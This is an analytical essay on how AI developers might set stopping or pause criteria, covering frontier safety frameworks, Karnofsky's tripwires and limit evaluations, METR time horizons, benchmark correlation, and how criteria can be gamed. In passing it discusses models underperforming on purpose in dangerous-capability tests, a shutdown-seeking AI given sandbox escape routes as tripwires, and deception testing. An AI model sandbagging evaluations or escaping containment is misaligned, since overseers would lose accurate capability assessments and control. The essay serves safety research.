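Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, quotes one for a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats. He objects that such wording, which he also finds in the OpenAI and Anthropic policies of the time, leaves a lot of room for interpretation about how to test for the capability. For example, an evaluator might look for better answers to exam questions or for novices who succeed in a laboratory. Google DeepMind's 2024 policy also let the company choose how to respond if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. It could put deployment or development on hold,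 or take extra precautions.

Meta's 2025 framework has a blunter rule. Meta must stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable one of several catastrophic scenarios if it cannot reduce the risk. One scenario is a fully automated attack that takes over a large company's network despite the latest security updates and multi-factor login. The word "uniquely" narrows the rule considerably, because Meta could argue that its model adds nothing new if a rival's model could already do the same. The rule is also a pause trigger despite its wording, since Meta could resume work once it found a way to reduce the risk.

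xAI's policy has numbers. In August 2025 the company said it would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. These numbers limit a model's behaviour and put no limit on its abilities. A much more capable model could pass easily if xAI trained it to refuse and to be honest.

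An earlier xAI draft did contain numerical capability thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that xAI removed them from the final version, but don't say why. They also report that xAI's model Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. An outsider who had relied on the draft would have expected xAI to act on that result, which the final policy doesn't address.

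Magic's 2024 trigger is the easiest of all to check. It was a score above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming-contest problems. Once a Magic model passed that mark, the company had to have tests for dangerous capabilities ready or halt development until it did. This was a sensible use for a public benchmark, because a false alarm would have led only to some extra testing. The mark would have been far too low as a stopping point, since several companies' models had passed it by early 2025.

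OpenAI's charter comes closest to permanently ending a developer's own work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. But the work would continue elsewhere, and nothing OpenAI itself achieved could trigger the clause. OpenAI would also have to judge that a rival was both safe and ahead, using evidence the rival might not share.

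Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published the most recent criterion on 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They don't put a number on this capability ceiling. Because it is relative to people, it might rise as people become more capable, for instance by using AI.

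### How firm are the promises?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under their model, a developer should commit in advance to pausing development or deployment if it can't bring its safeguards up to the required level. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

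The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so a large part of the shortfall can't be due to the difficulty of the subject.

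The study graded only what developers had written. A company with strict internal rules and a short public policy would score badly, and one that set a detailed threshold far too high could score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The low scores therefore don't show which companies would actually stop, but they do suggest that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had broken its promise.

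Vague wording also has a legal advantage. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. "We will halt at 50 percent" is much easier to violate than "we may consider pausing". OpenAI has a separate document for the Californian and European rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it mostly concerns models that OpenAI has already deployed, so it does little to set an end point for development.

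### Karnofsky's tripwires

Developers mostly published their thresholds without explaining how they had chosen them. Karnofsky tried to supply a method for choosing them in a follow-up to the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He calls it a sketch and bases it on rough damage estimates and conversations with AI companies, government institutes and subject experts. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

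A good tripwire, on his account, meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for a model with the capability to endanger society.
- Bringing the risk down could require difficult safeguards. If a cheap fix is available, developers can simply apply it early.
- Without those safeguards, the damage could be very high. He looked for a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.
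- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a decisive test.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The second criterion makes sense for a pause trigger but not for a completion criterion, since a developer that has decided to finish isn't waiting for a safeguard. The other four would still be useful to a developer that bases its list on dangers.

His decisive tests are "limit evals" (limit evaluations), the hardest tests of a capability that someone could, in principle, run within a year or so and use for major decisions. Each is meant to be about as hard as the act people fear, but without its consequences. He proposes six tripwires and outlines how to test for each.

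| Tripwire | Limit evaluation |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices with the model attempt equally hard but harmless laboratory work; a control group goes without it |
| Raising a mid-level state weapons programme to the standard of top experts | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally require the best specialists |
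| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Persuasion experts use the model to try to beat the best known cost per changed vote |
| Raising a mid-level state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Cyber operators with the model attempt very difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | Vulnerability researchers use the model, and evaluators measure how much faster they work |
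| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Models attempt the real work of AI researchers, and the developer watches for faster progress |

The weapons test has a Cold War precedent in the Nth Country Experiment. To measure how easily other countries could design a nuclear weapon, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to try it without classified information.

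Most AI tests are much easier than that. For example, a model might answer multiple-choice questions about pathogens. If it does badly, it almost certainly can't guide a novice through making a weapon, which requires that knowledge and much more. But the evaluator learns very little if the model does well. Karnofsky would therefore design easy-to-run tests as prerequisites for the limit evaluation, so that failing one is strong evidence that the model would fail the limit evaluation too.

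A model that passes the limit evaluation may still lack the dangerous capability, since a controlled test never fully matches real conditions, but by then no harder test is available. Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. This matters for any stopping rule because a developer that didn't want to stop could otherwise keep asking for another test.

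Limit evaluations are fairly simple for a developer that has listed what it wants. The imaginary company with 200 maintenance jobs can give the model real maintenance work. A developer worried about weapons has to use a harmless substitute, and people can dispute whether the substitute is hard enough.

Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research is also an alternative to OpenAI's self-improvement threshold. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of a top company's main capability research teams, or the equivalent, at a similar total cost. A model would also cross it by dramatically speeding up AI progress compared with 2022 to 2024. Matching human teams at a similar cost is enough, because a developer could then run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of additional researchers. This tripwire would probably be crossed well before OpenAI's, and a company could test for it by comparing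 the model with its existing staff.

He thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some of the others. He also says realistic tests of AI research are difficult, because some of the work takes months to show results and requires a large computing budget.

### A red line at two months

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* ends by tentatively proposing that development halt when an existing measure, METR's 50% time horizon, passes two months. An independent body would decide when this had happened. Two months is a rough guess at how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The post calls the figure somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive.

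The proposal is far more specific than "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but "two months" is ambiguous. It could mean two months of work, about 334 hours, or two calendar months, about 1,460 hours. The first is the natural reading because METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people.

The difference changes the date considerably. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to two working months takes log₂(334 ÷ 16), or about 4.4, doublings, while reaching 1,460 hours takes about 6.5. The table shows when models would reach the threshold if the horizon was exactly 16 hours in mid-March 2026 and kept doubling at a constant rate.

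| Doubling time | Two working months | Two calendar months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's figure for models since 2024) | April 2027 | October 2027 | 6 months |
| 3.5 months (the post's figure) | June 2027 | February 2028 | 7.5 months |
| 4 months (Anthropic's estimate in 2026) | September 2027 | May 2028 | 8.5 months |
| 196 days (METR's figure for the period since 2019) | July 2028 | September 2029 | 14 months |

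An auditor and a developer could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree by more than half a year about when work must stop, which is long enough for two more doublings if the trend is fast.

The post estimates that there are "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare". If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, it will become about 116 times longer in that time. To reach 334 hours, models would have to start from about 2.9 hours, far below METR's figure for Mythos. To reach 1,460 hours, they would have to start from about 12.6 hours, which is much closer to that figure. The two-year estimate therefore fits calendar time better, although the post's comparison with a researcher writing a paper suggests working time. The estimate is also rough and may simply be generous. Writing "334 hours of skilled work" would remove the ambiguity.

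The table's dates also depend on an uncertain starting point. If Mythos's horizon was really 30 hours, models would reach the threshold almost one doubling earlier. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could yet certify that a model had reached 334 hours.

A model at the line would still fail half of its two-month tasks, but it could do many shorter ones reliably, and a company could run many copies at once. Those copies might speed up AI research considerably before any of them could be trusted to finish a paper. That is a reason to take seriously the post's own worry that two months is too permissive. One commenter wanted to stop immediately, partly because each new model makes a later pause harder. Another agreed that this would be ideal but thought a future red line would be easier to accept politically.

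The proposal doesn't include a condition for resuming work. If OpenAI replaced its current self-improvement threshold with this one and kept the rest of the rule, reaching it would trigger a pause until OpenAI had specified its safeguards. On its own, the proposal would be the closest thing here to a completion criterion, though the post presents it as a warning line and doesn't claim that two months is all the capability anyone should want.

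## Can a finite set of tasks stand for general danger?

A developer that stops because it fears stronger models can't list every harmful thing they might do, so the tasks it does list have to stand for the rest. If failing those tasks were reliable evidence that a model was too weak to do any serious harm, a few hundred tasks with a pass mark could serve as a general limit.

The main reason to think a finite set of tasks might stand for general danger is that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common.

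### Why a short list might be enough

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with that correlation will put a random pair of models in the same order about three times in four. Two benchmarks from the same category, such as two maths tests, correlate only slightly more strongly (0.79) than two from different categories (0.68), so a model's coding score is a fairly good guide to its maths score.

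In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in people. Those who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on seemingly unrelated ones. He proposed a single underlying factor, which he called general intelligence, or *g*. Researchers now look for a similar factor in AI models, often using principal component analysis.

They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then choose a weight for each benchmark so that the weighted sum of scores varies as much as possible across models. That sum is the first principal component. If it accounts for most of the variance (the spread of the scores around their averages), one number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the table. The second component does the same for the remaining variation.

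*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this to 77 language models from 21 families. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance. A second component, mostly mathematics and code, and a third, mostly programming, brought the total to about 97 percent.

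"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted a curve relating scores on simple benchmarks to scores on tests in which a model acts as an agent. The curve was fitted using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on the agent tests. A developer could hope to use the same method to estimate a model's chances at a dangerous task from its results on harmless ones.

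Epoch's Capabilities Index turns the common factor into a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model *m* has a capability C, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that point. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score σ(−2), or 12 percent, and GPT-5 would score σ(2.2), or 90 percent.

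Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the benchmarks share enough models for the fit to compare two models that never took the same test. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number explained 81 percent of the variance on average. It also explained 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

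Epoch AI now builds the index from 41 benchmarks and publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each one. A developer could therefore promise to stop at a stated index value without listing any dangers. Measuring that value wouldn't take many tasks, because a few benchmarks with difficulties near the limit would provide most of the information. Tests far below the limit are useless for this, since every recent model passes them, and so are tests far above it.

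### What the common factor leaves out

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch points out that METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Rankings may differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models. A developer would apply its criterion to its newest models, where this source of agreement is missing.

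The size of the factor also depends on which models and benchmarks go into the table. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Its first component accounted for about half the variance, well below Ruan and colleagues' figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three with another that found one, and attributes the conflict partly to test collections that cover too few abilities.

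A large common factor can mean that abilities really rise together, or that people keep writing similar tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* leans towards the second explanation and treats the overlap as a limitation of current benchmarks.

Epoch's second component was only borderline significant, but it was interpretable. Models that scored high on it were good at working through tasks on a computer and comparatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, so Epoch called it "Claudiness". This pattern matches Anthropic's apparent priorities, which suggests that a developer can deliberately improve some abilities faster than others.

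Epoch describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on every task, so developers can only improve performance on all tasks at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. It considers developers' heavy investment in specialised training data stronger evidence, although that data might also improve models generally.

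A limit on the index would hold back every ability in the deep world, but in the contingent world a developer could stay under the limit while training one dangerous skill very hard. Epoch suggests testing which world we are in by finding an unusual benchmark, with no answers in the training data, and checking whether its scores follow the common factor. Many dangerous tasks are probably unusual in this sense, since responsible developers have no reason to train for them, but the test is also hardest to run on those tasks.

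Even with a perfect common factor, two abilities that rise in step could become dangerous at very different index values. Epoch can estimate a benchmark's difficulty because many models have attempted it, but nobody can estimate the difficulty of releasing a pathogen that way. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because few models have done well on them so far. A developer could likewise overestimate the difficulty of an act no model has yet carried out, and would then set its limit too high.

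### Tasks from an open domain

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that a benchmark of general ability cannot exist, because any real benchmark is specific and finite, and its makers mostly choose tasks that are easy for them to collect. They compare benchmarks that people treated as general, such as ImageNet for recognising objects and GLUE for understanding language, to a museum that Grover visits in a 1974 Sesame Street children's book. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are an odd assortment, and the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

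Their objection concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what people use it to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. The paper concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless. That seems too harsh for ranking models, where even a badly defined test can be informative, but weak construct validity is a serious defect in a test that is supposed to stand for danger.

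The imaginary developer with 200 maintenance jobs can mostly avoid this problem by drawing the jobs at random from its own records. A model's score can then be used to estimate how well it would do on all the jobs in those records. Nobody has a record of the catastrophes that AI models might cause, so a list of dangerous tasks can't be a random sample of them. The common factor is a partial answer to Raji and colleagues, because it shows that even an arbitrary collection of tests can track something shared, but researchers have found it only among existing tests.

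Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives another reason why success on one task may be weak evidence of success on the next. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system skilled at almost any task. A person who plays excellent chess must have learned it, and so can probably learn other things, but a chess program may be able to do nothing else. Chollet concludes that no task demonstrates intelligence unless it requires acquiring new skills across a broad range of problems. He accepts performance on a task as a good measure when the task is all the developer wants. On that view, a finite list is a good measure for the maintenance developer but a much weaker one for the frightened developer.

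Skill gained by training on specific tasks can still be dangerous, though. A model that has memorised thousands of ways to break into computers is a threat even if it learns nothing new. Developers can also train a model in the skills on a list without training it in the skills left off, or the reverse, so a list of tasks makes a poor completion criterion. A model might pass without the general ability the list was meant to detect, or fail while being very good at something harmful that the list leaves out.

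Chollet's remedy is to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before, and to measure how efficiently the system learns them. His benchmark, ARC, uses abstract visual puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with exposing failures that high scores on familiar tasks can hide, but warns that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Learning efficiency is also only part of what makes a model dangerous, because a model that learns inefficiently can still acquire dangerous abilities if it has enough data.

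### Combinations, copies and tools

Harm often takes several steps, and evaluators tend to test the steps separately. Suppose an attack requires a model to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, trick an employee and cover its tracks, and the model succeeds at each step 40 percent of the time. With one attempt at each step, it completes the whole attack about 3 percent of the time. If it can see when a step has failed and make up to five independent attempts at each, it completes each step about 92 percent of the time and the whole attack about 72 percent of the time. An evaluator who saw only four scores of 40 percent could easily miss how likely the whole attack is to succeed with retries.

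A model may also learn to perform a missing step while it works. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that language models can learn from material in their instructions without further training. A model that narrowly fails every component test might therefore pass once someone gives it the right examples. Evaluators could test the whole sequence of steps, but the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of steps.

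The damage a skill can do also depends on things outside the model. A model that persuades one employee in a thousand to reveal a password would fail almost any test of persuasion. If it messaged 10,000 employees, it would collect about ten passwords, and some attackers need only one. Barnett and Thiergart warn that even AI systems below human level could make unprecedented attacks possible through automation. The same model becomes more dangerous when it can run code or reach the internet, or when someone steals its weights and removes its safeguards. It can become less dangerous when defenders fix their software. A fixed task set with a fixed harness tests the model in only one of these situations, so the danger can change while the score stays the same.

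A model can also do harm before it matches people at most things. Go programs beat the world's best players while still having a weakness that much weaker players could exploit once they knew about it. Before those matches, most people would have assumed that only a player without such a weakness could beat a champion. Chess programs beat grandmasters by searching far more positions than a person could, without matching their intuition. Similarly, a model that scores zero for long-term memory on an AGI checklist could still be very good at writing malware.

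Karnofsky's easier tests are useful because failing them is supposed to show that a model would also fail the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that this inference fails if the model can do the dangerous task another way. The same problem affects any list that treats a human skill as a prerequisite for harm. A model that can't plan a laboratory experiment, for example, might make up for it by suggesting a thousand designs and using simulations that take little compute to choose among them.

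### Abilities nobody thought to test

A task set can include only the dangers its writers have thought of. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to get around this with a tripwire. Its designers give an AI the primary goal of being shut down and place it inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, and there is an off switch outside it. For each ability that worries them, the designers provide a way out that would be easy for an AI with that ability. One way out might be a set of puzzles about what other people are thinking, which an AI capable of manipulating people should be able to solve. Another might be a website that the AI has to visit only once.

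These ways out are in effect a finite set of tasks, and the AI has a reason to try its best at them. One task can also stand for several dangers. Conitzer suggests that an AI able to manipulate people could probably get one of them to visit the website, so that task might reveal manipulation as well as unauthorised internet access. But he acknowledges that designers may forget some dangerous capabilities. If people respond to each shutdown by making escape a little harder, he expects a danger they didn't anticipate to emerge eventually.

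Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data that identifies biological threats human experts have missed. The experts couldn't have written a test for those threats. They also might not be able to rely on an earlier warning sign, because a single advance may produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability at the same time.

A possible real case of a task set missing a danger came up in early December 2026, when US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The agencies, along with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies, urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. An issue of the newsletter thezvi cited the episode in warning that AI will gain abilities people had not considered, and that it is a mistake to assume AI will only do a given list of things.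 The details were still unclear, and cyberattacks were already on most developers' lists, but a task set built around software flaws might well have missed an advance in breaking encryption.

The argument from unforeseen abilities is hard to answer because nobody can count abilities they haven't thought of, but it doesn't show that every finite list of tasks is useless. If unforeseen dangers rise with the common factor, a developer can allow for them by stopping early, and the important question is how early to stop.

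### Ten routes to harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten separate ways for a model to help cause a catastrophe, and each becomes possible at its own value of a capability index. These ten values are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer knows the distribution's mean but not the individual values, and it sets its list of tasks so that the list is triggered 5 points below the mean.

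A given route opens before the list trips if its value is more than one standard deviation below the common value, which has a probability of 16 percent. But the developer needs all ten routes to stay closed until the list trips. If the routes are independent, the probability of that is only 0.841¹⁰, or about 18 percent, which leaves an 82 percent chance that at least one opens too early. The earliest of the ten opens, on average, 7.7 points below the common value, so a margin of 5 points is usually too small.

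The table shows the effect larger margins would have. The last column assumes the index rises 15 points a year, about the recent pace of Epoch's index.

| Margin below the common value | A given route opens early | At least one of ten opens early | Margin in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16% | 82% | 4 |
| 10 points | 2.3% | 21% | 8 |
| 13 points | 0.5% | 5% | 10 |
| 15 points | 0.1% | 1.3% | 12 |

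To cut the risk to 5 percent, the developer needs a margin of about 13 points, or some ten months of progress.

Treating the ten routes as independent is pessimistic. If they all opened at the same index value, the risk with a 5-point margin would be 16 percent, the same as for one route. With a correlation of 0.5 between the routes, it would be about 54 percent. Real routes probably cluster to some extent, since two kinds of cyberattack have more in common than a cyberattack and a biological weapon.

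The margin depends less on the number of routes than on how widely they scatter. With a hundred independent routes instead of ten, keeping the risk to 5 percent would require a margin of about 16 points, only 3 more. If the standard deviation were 10 points instead of 5, the margin for ten routes would double to about 26 points, or some 20 months of progress. The margin can therefore cover many dangers the developer has overlooked, provided that they become possible at roughly the same general level of capability as the ones it knows about.

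Nobody has measured that scatter for real dangers, and the contingent world would make it larger. The normal distribution also assumes that extreme cases are very rare. A specialised model trained hard on one dangerous skill could open a route 30 points early, and none of the margins in the table would be large enough to cover that.

### What a failed test proves

The ten-routes example assumes that the developer can measure a model's index value exactly. In practice, much of the evidence that a model is safe comes from tasks it failed, and this evidence is weaker than it looks.

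Suppose a model makes 60 independent attempts at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 4.9 percent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the model's success rate on the stand-in is below about 5 percent. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

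A success rate just under 5 percent is too low to be much use to a customer, but it can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. In a hundred independent attempts, a model with a 5 percent success rate would have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With a 1 percent success rate, the chance would still be 63 percent.

The strength of this evidence also depends on whether the 60 attempts were at one task or at 60 different ones. Sixty failures at the same task are evidence only about that task. If the evaluator drew 60 tasks at random from a large pool, the failures put an upper bound on the model's average success rate across the pool. But a model that always succeeded at one in 30 of the pool's tasks, and never at the rest, would still have a 13 percent chance of failing all 60. Neither design provides evidence about a dangerous task that isn't in the pool.

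All the attempts usually share the same harness as well, so a poor harness can make them all fail. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of a common type. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. More attempts with the original setup would have measured the low success rate more precisely, but would not have shown what the model could do with a better one.

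Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. One success proves that the ability exists, whereas a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't find the right method or that the model underperformed on purpose. *Declare and Justify* lists the assumptions needed to treat failure as evidence of safety. The evaluators must have considered all the relevant threats and brought out the model's full ability, and success on the test must be necessary for success at the dangerous act. The paper proposes requiring developers to justify each assumption publicly and halting development where the justification is inadequate.

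Barnett and Thiergart's claim about upper limits is too strong for very weak models. GPT-2 could barely keep a paragraph coherent, and people can be confident that it couldn't run a weapons programme because it failed at far easier tasks. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that failed tests could in principle be good evidence that a model lacks an ability, as long as the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out the model's abilities. A model acting on its own is a harder case, because it might use its abilities in ways that no human evaluator has discovered. Developers need a criterion for models near the limit, though, where success and failure are both plausible and a failed test is hardest to interpret.

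### Narrow lists and broad ones

A narrow list contains a few tasks that closely resemble particular harms, as Karnofsky's limit evaluations do. When a model passes one of these tasks, the developer has a good reason to stop. But the list gives little evidence about routes to harm that its writers left out, so a developer that relied on it could continue long after one of those routes became feasible.

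A broad list covers many kinds of skill, or uses an index to summarise them. It is more likely to catch a danger that nobody named, but harmless skills can also trigger it. Suppose a list has 40 independent tests, and a model that poses no serious danger has a 5 percent chance of passing each one. If passing any test ends development, the probability of a false alarm is 87 percent. The developer could use the average score instead, but then a model with one dangerous strength could stay under the limit if it were mediocre at everything else.

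A false alarm under a pause trigger like Magic's leads only to some extra testing, but under a completion criterion it rules out every later improvement. In the ten-routes example, a list with a 13-point margin would trip on average about four months before the first route opened, and the developer would have to stop there permanently.

The developer could agree to resume if an investigation found nothing dangerous. It would then have a pause trigger instead of a completion criterion, and the investigators would have to judge the model's safety from the tests it had failed.

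## Who would game the criterion, and in which direction?

On an ordinary benchmark, a developer wants a high score, because high scores bring in customers and investors. But if passing would end its work on stronger models, it has a reason to want a low score. An auditor would then have to check whether the score understates the model's ability, as well as whether it overstates it.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and might do so if it benefits from its models seeming weak. A completion criterion would make that benefit very large.

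When the list describes something the developer wants to announce, the developer has the usual incentive to declare it complete too soon. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. A start-up that would win fame or a bonus payment by completing its list has a similar incentive. One company can also have incentives in both directions. The hypothetical developer with 200 maintenance jobs would like to tell customers that its model does the work of an engineer, and to tell its auditor that the model can't do that work yet.

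Most of the usual protections guard against inflated scores. For example, evaluators throw out leaked questions and count cheating as failure. Both steps tend to lower the score, so a developer that wanted to keep building would welcome them.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. All four could affect a completion criterion, and each can push the score up or down.

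Regressional Goodhart occurs when a score is partly ability and partly luck, because anyone who selects for the score also selects for luck. Suppose the maintenance developer trains ten versions of its model, whose true success rates average 84 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck on the test adds a spread of the same size. The lowest-scoring version will, on average, score about 6.5 points below the mean, or 77.5 percent. Only half of that gap reflects lower ability, so the developer could submit this version and miss its 80 percent pass mark with a model whose true rate is nearly 81 percent. A developer that wanted to pass could submit the highest-scoring version and gain just as much from luck. Retesting the chosen version on fresh jobs removes the luck, but the developer still has the other nine versions, so the criterion has to apply to its strongest model.

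In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Scores on different benchmarks rise together among models trained in the usual way. A model whose developer has drilled it on the listed tasks, or carefully kept it away from them, is outside that range, and its score may be a poor guide to its other abilities. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that this failure is harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart, because the relationship can change sharply and with little warning.

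Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing the thing it measures, like a teacher who alters the grades. A developer could delete the training data that helps specifically with the 200 test jobs. The score would fall, but the model would be just as good at the thousands of similar jobs that customers bring.

The adversarial kind involves other people with goals of their own. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer could similarly game a rule set by someone else. If the rule ends work once any single model passes a test, the developer could build one model that finds faults and another that repairs them, let each fail the test, and sell them as a pair.

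The damage from gaming a criterion depends on how large the errors in the measure can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails, where very large gaps are not so rare, favour Goodhart effects. Small, unrelated scoring mistakes on 200 jobs mostly cancel out, but a single flaw in the harness that lets a model pass or fail all 200 produces a much larger gap. An auditor should therefore probably spend more time on what the jobs share than on any one of them.

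In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers some forms of the problem unavoidable. A well-written criterion can make gaming harder to do and easier to notice, but can't rule it out.

### Keeping the score low

The easiest way to get a low score is to test half-heartedly. A developer can give its testers a small budget and a basic harness, then report truthfully that the model failed. The elicitation rules in the criterion are meant to prevent this, and the strongest rule would require fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* lists fine-tuning on examples of optimal behaviour as a remedy for models that underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning should also help when the prompts are bad, because if the model already has the ability, training on a modest number of good solutions should bring it out.

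But someone has to write those solutions, which gets harder as the tasks approach the limit of what experts can do. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a skill it didn't have before, so if a model passes only after weeks of fine-tuning, the developer will say that the testers created the ability. That objection is fair for capabilities the developer wants, but it matters much less for dangerous ones, because someone who stole the weights could do the same training.

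The paper also proposes ensuring that general capability rises smoothly from one tested model to the next, so that a result far below the trend would stand out. But a developer that held back every model by the same amount would still produce a smooth curve.

Capability work continues until the judge announces a pass, so a developer could also prolong it by testing only the models it releases and keeping its strongest one internal, or by giving testers too little time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. Apollo gave the short window as one reason why the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose three days to get a particular result, and it published Apollo's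 caveat. But three days would be far too short for a week-long maintenance job or three months of elicitation.

A criterion could require a test after every fixed amount of training and treat a missed test as a pass. The developer would then want the auditor to be punctual and would need some protection against a late one. A model can also improve between tests without further training if someone writes a better harness for it.

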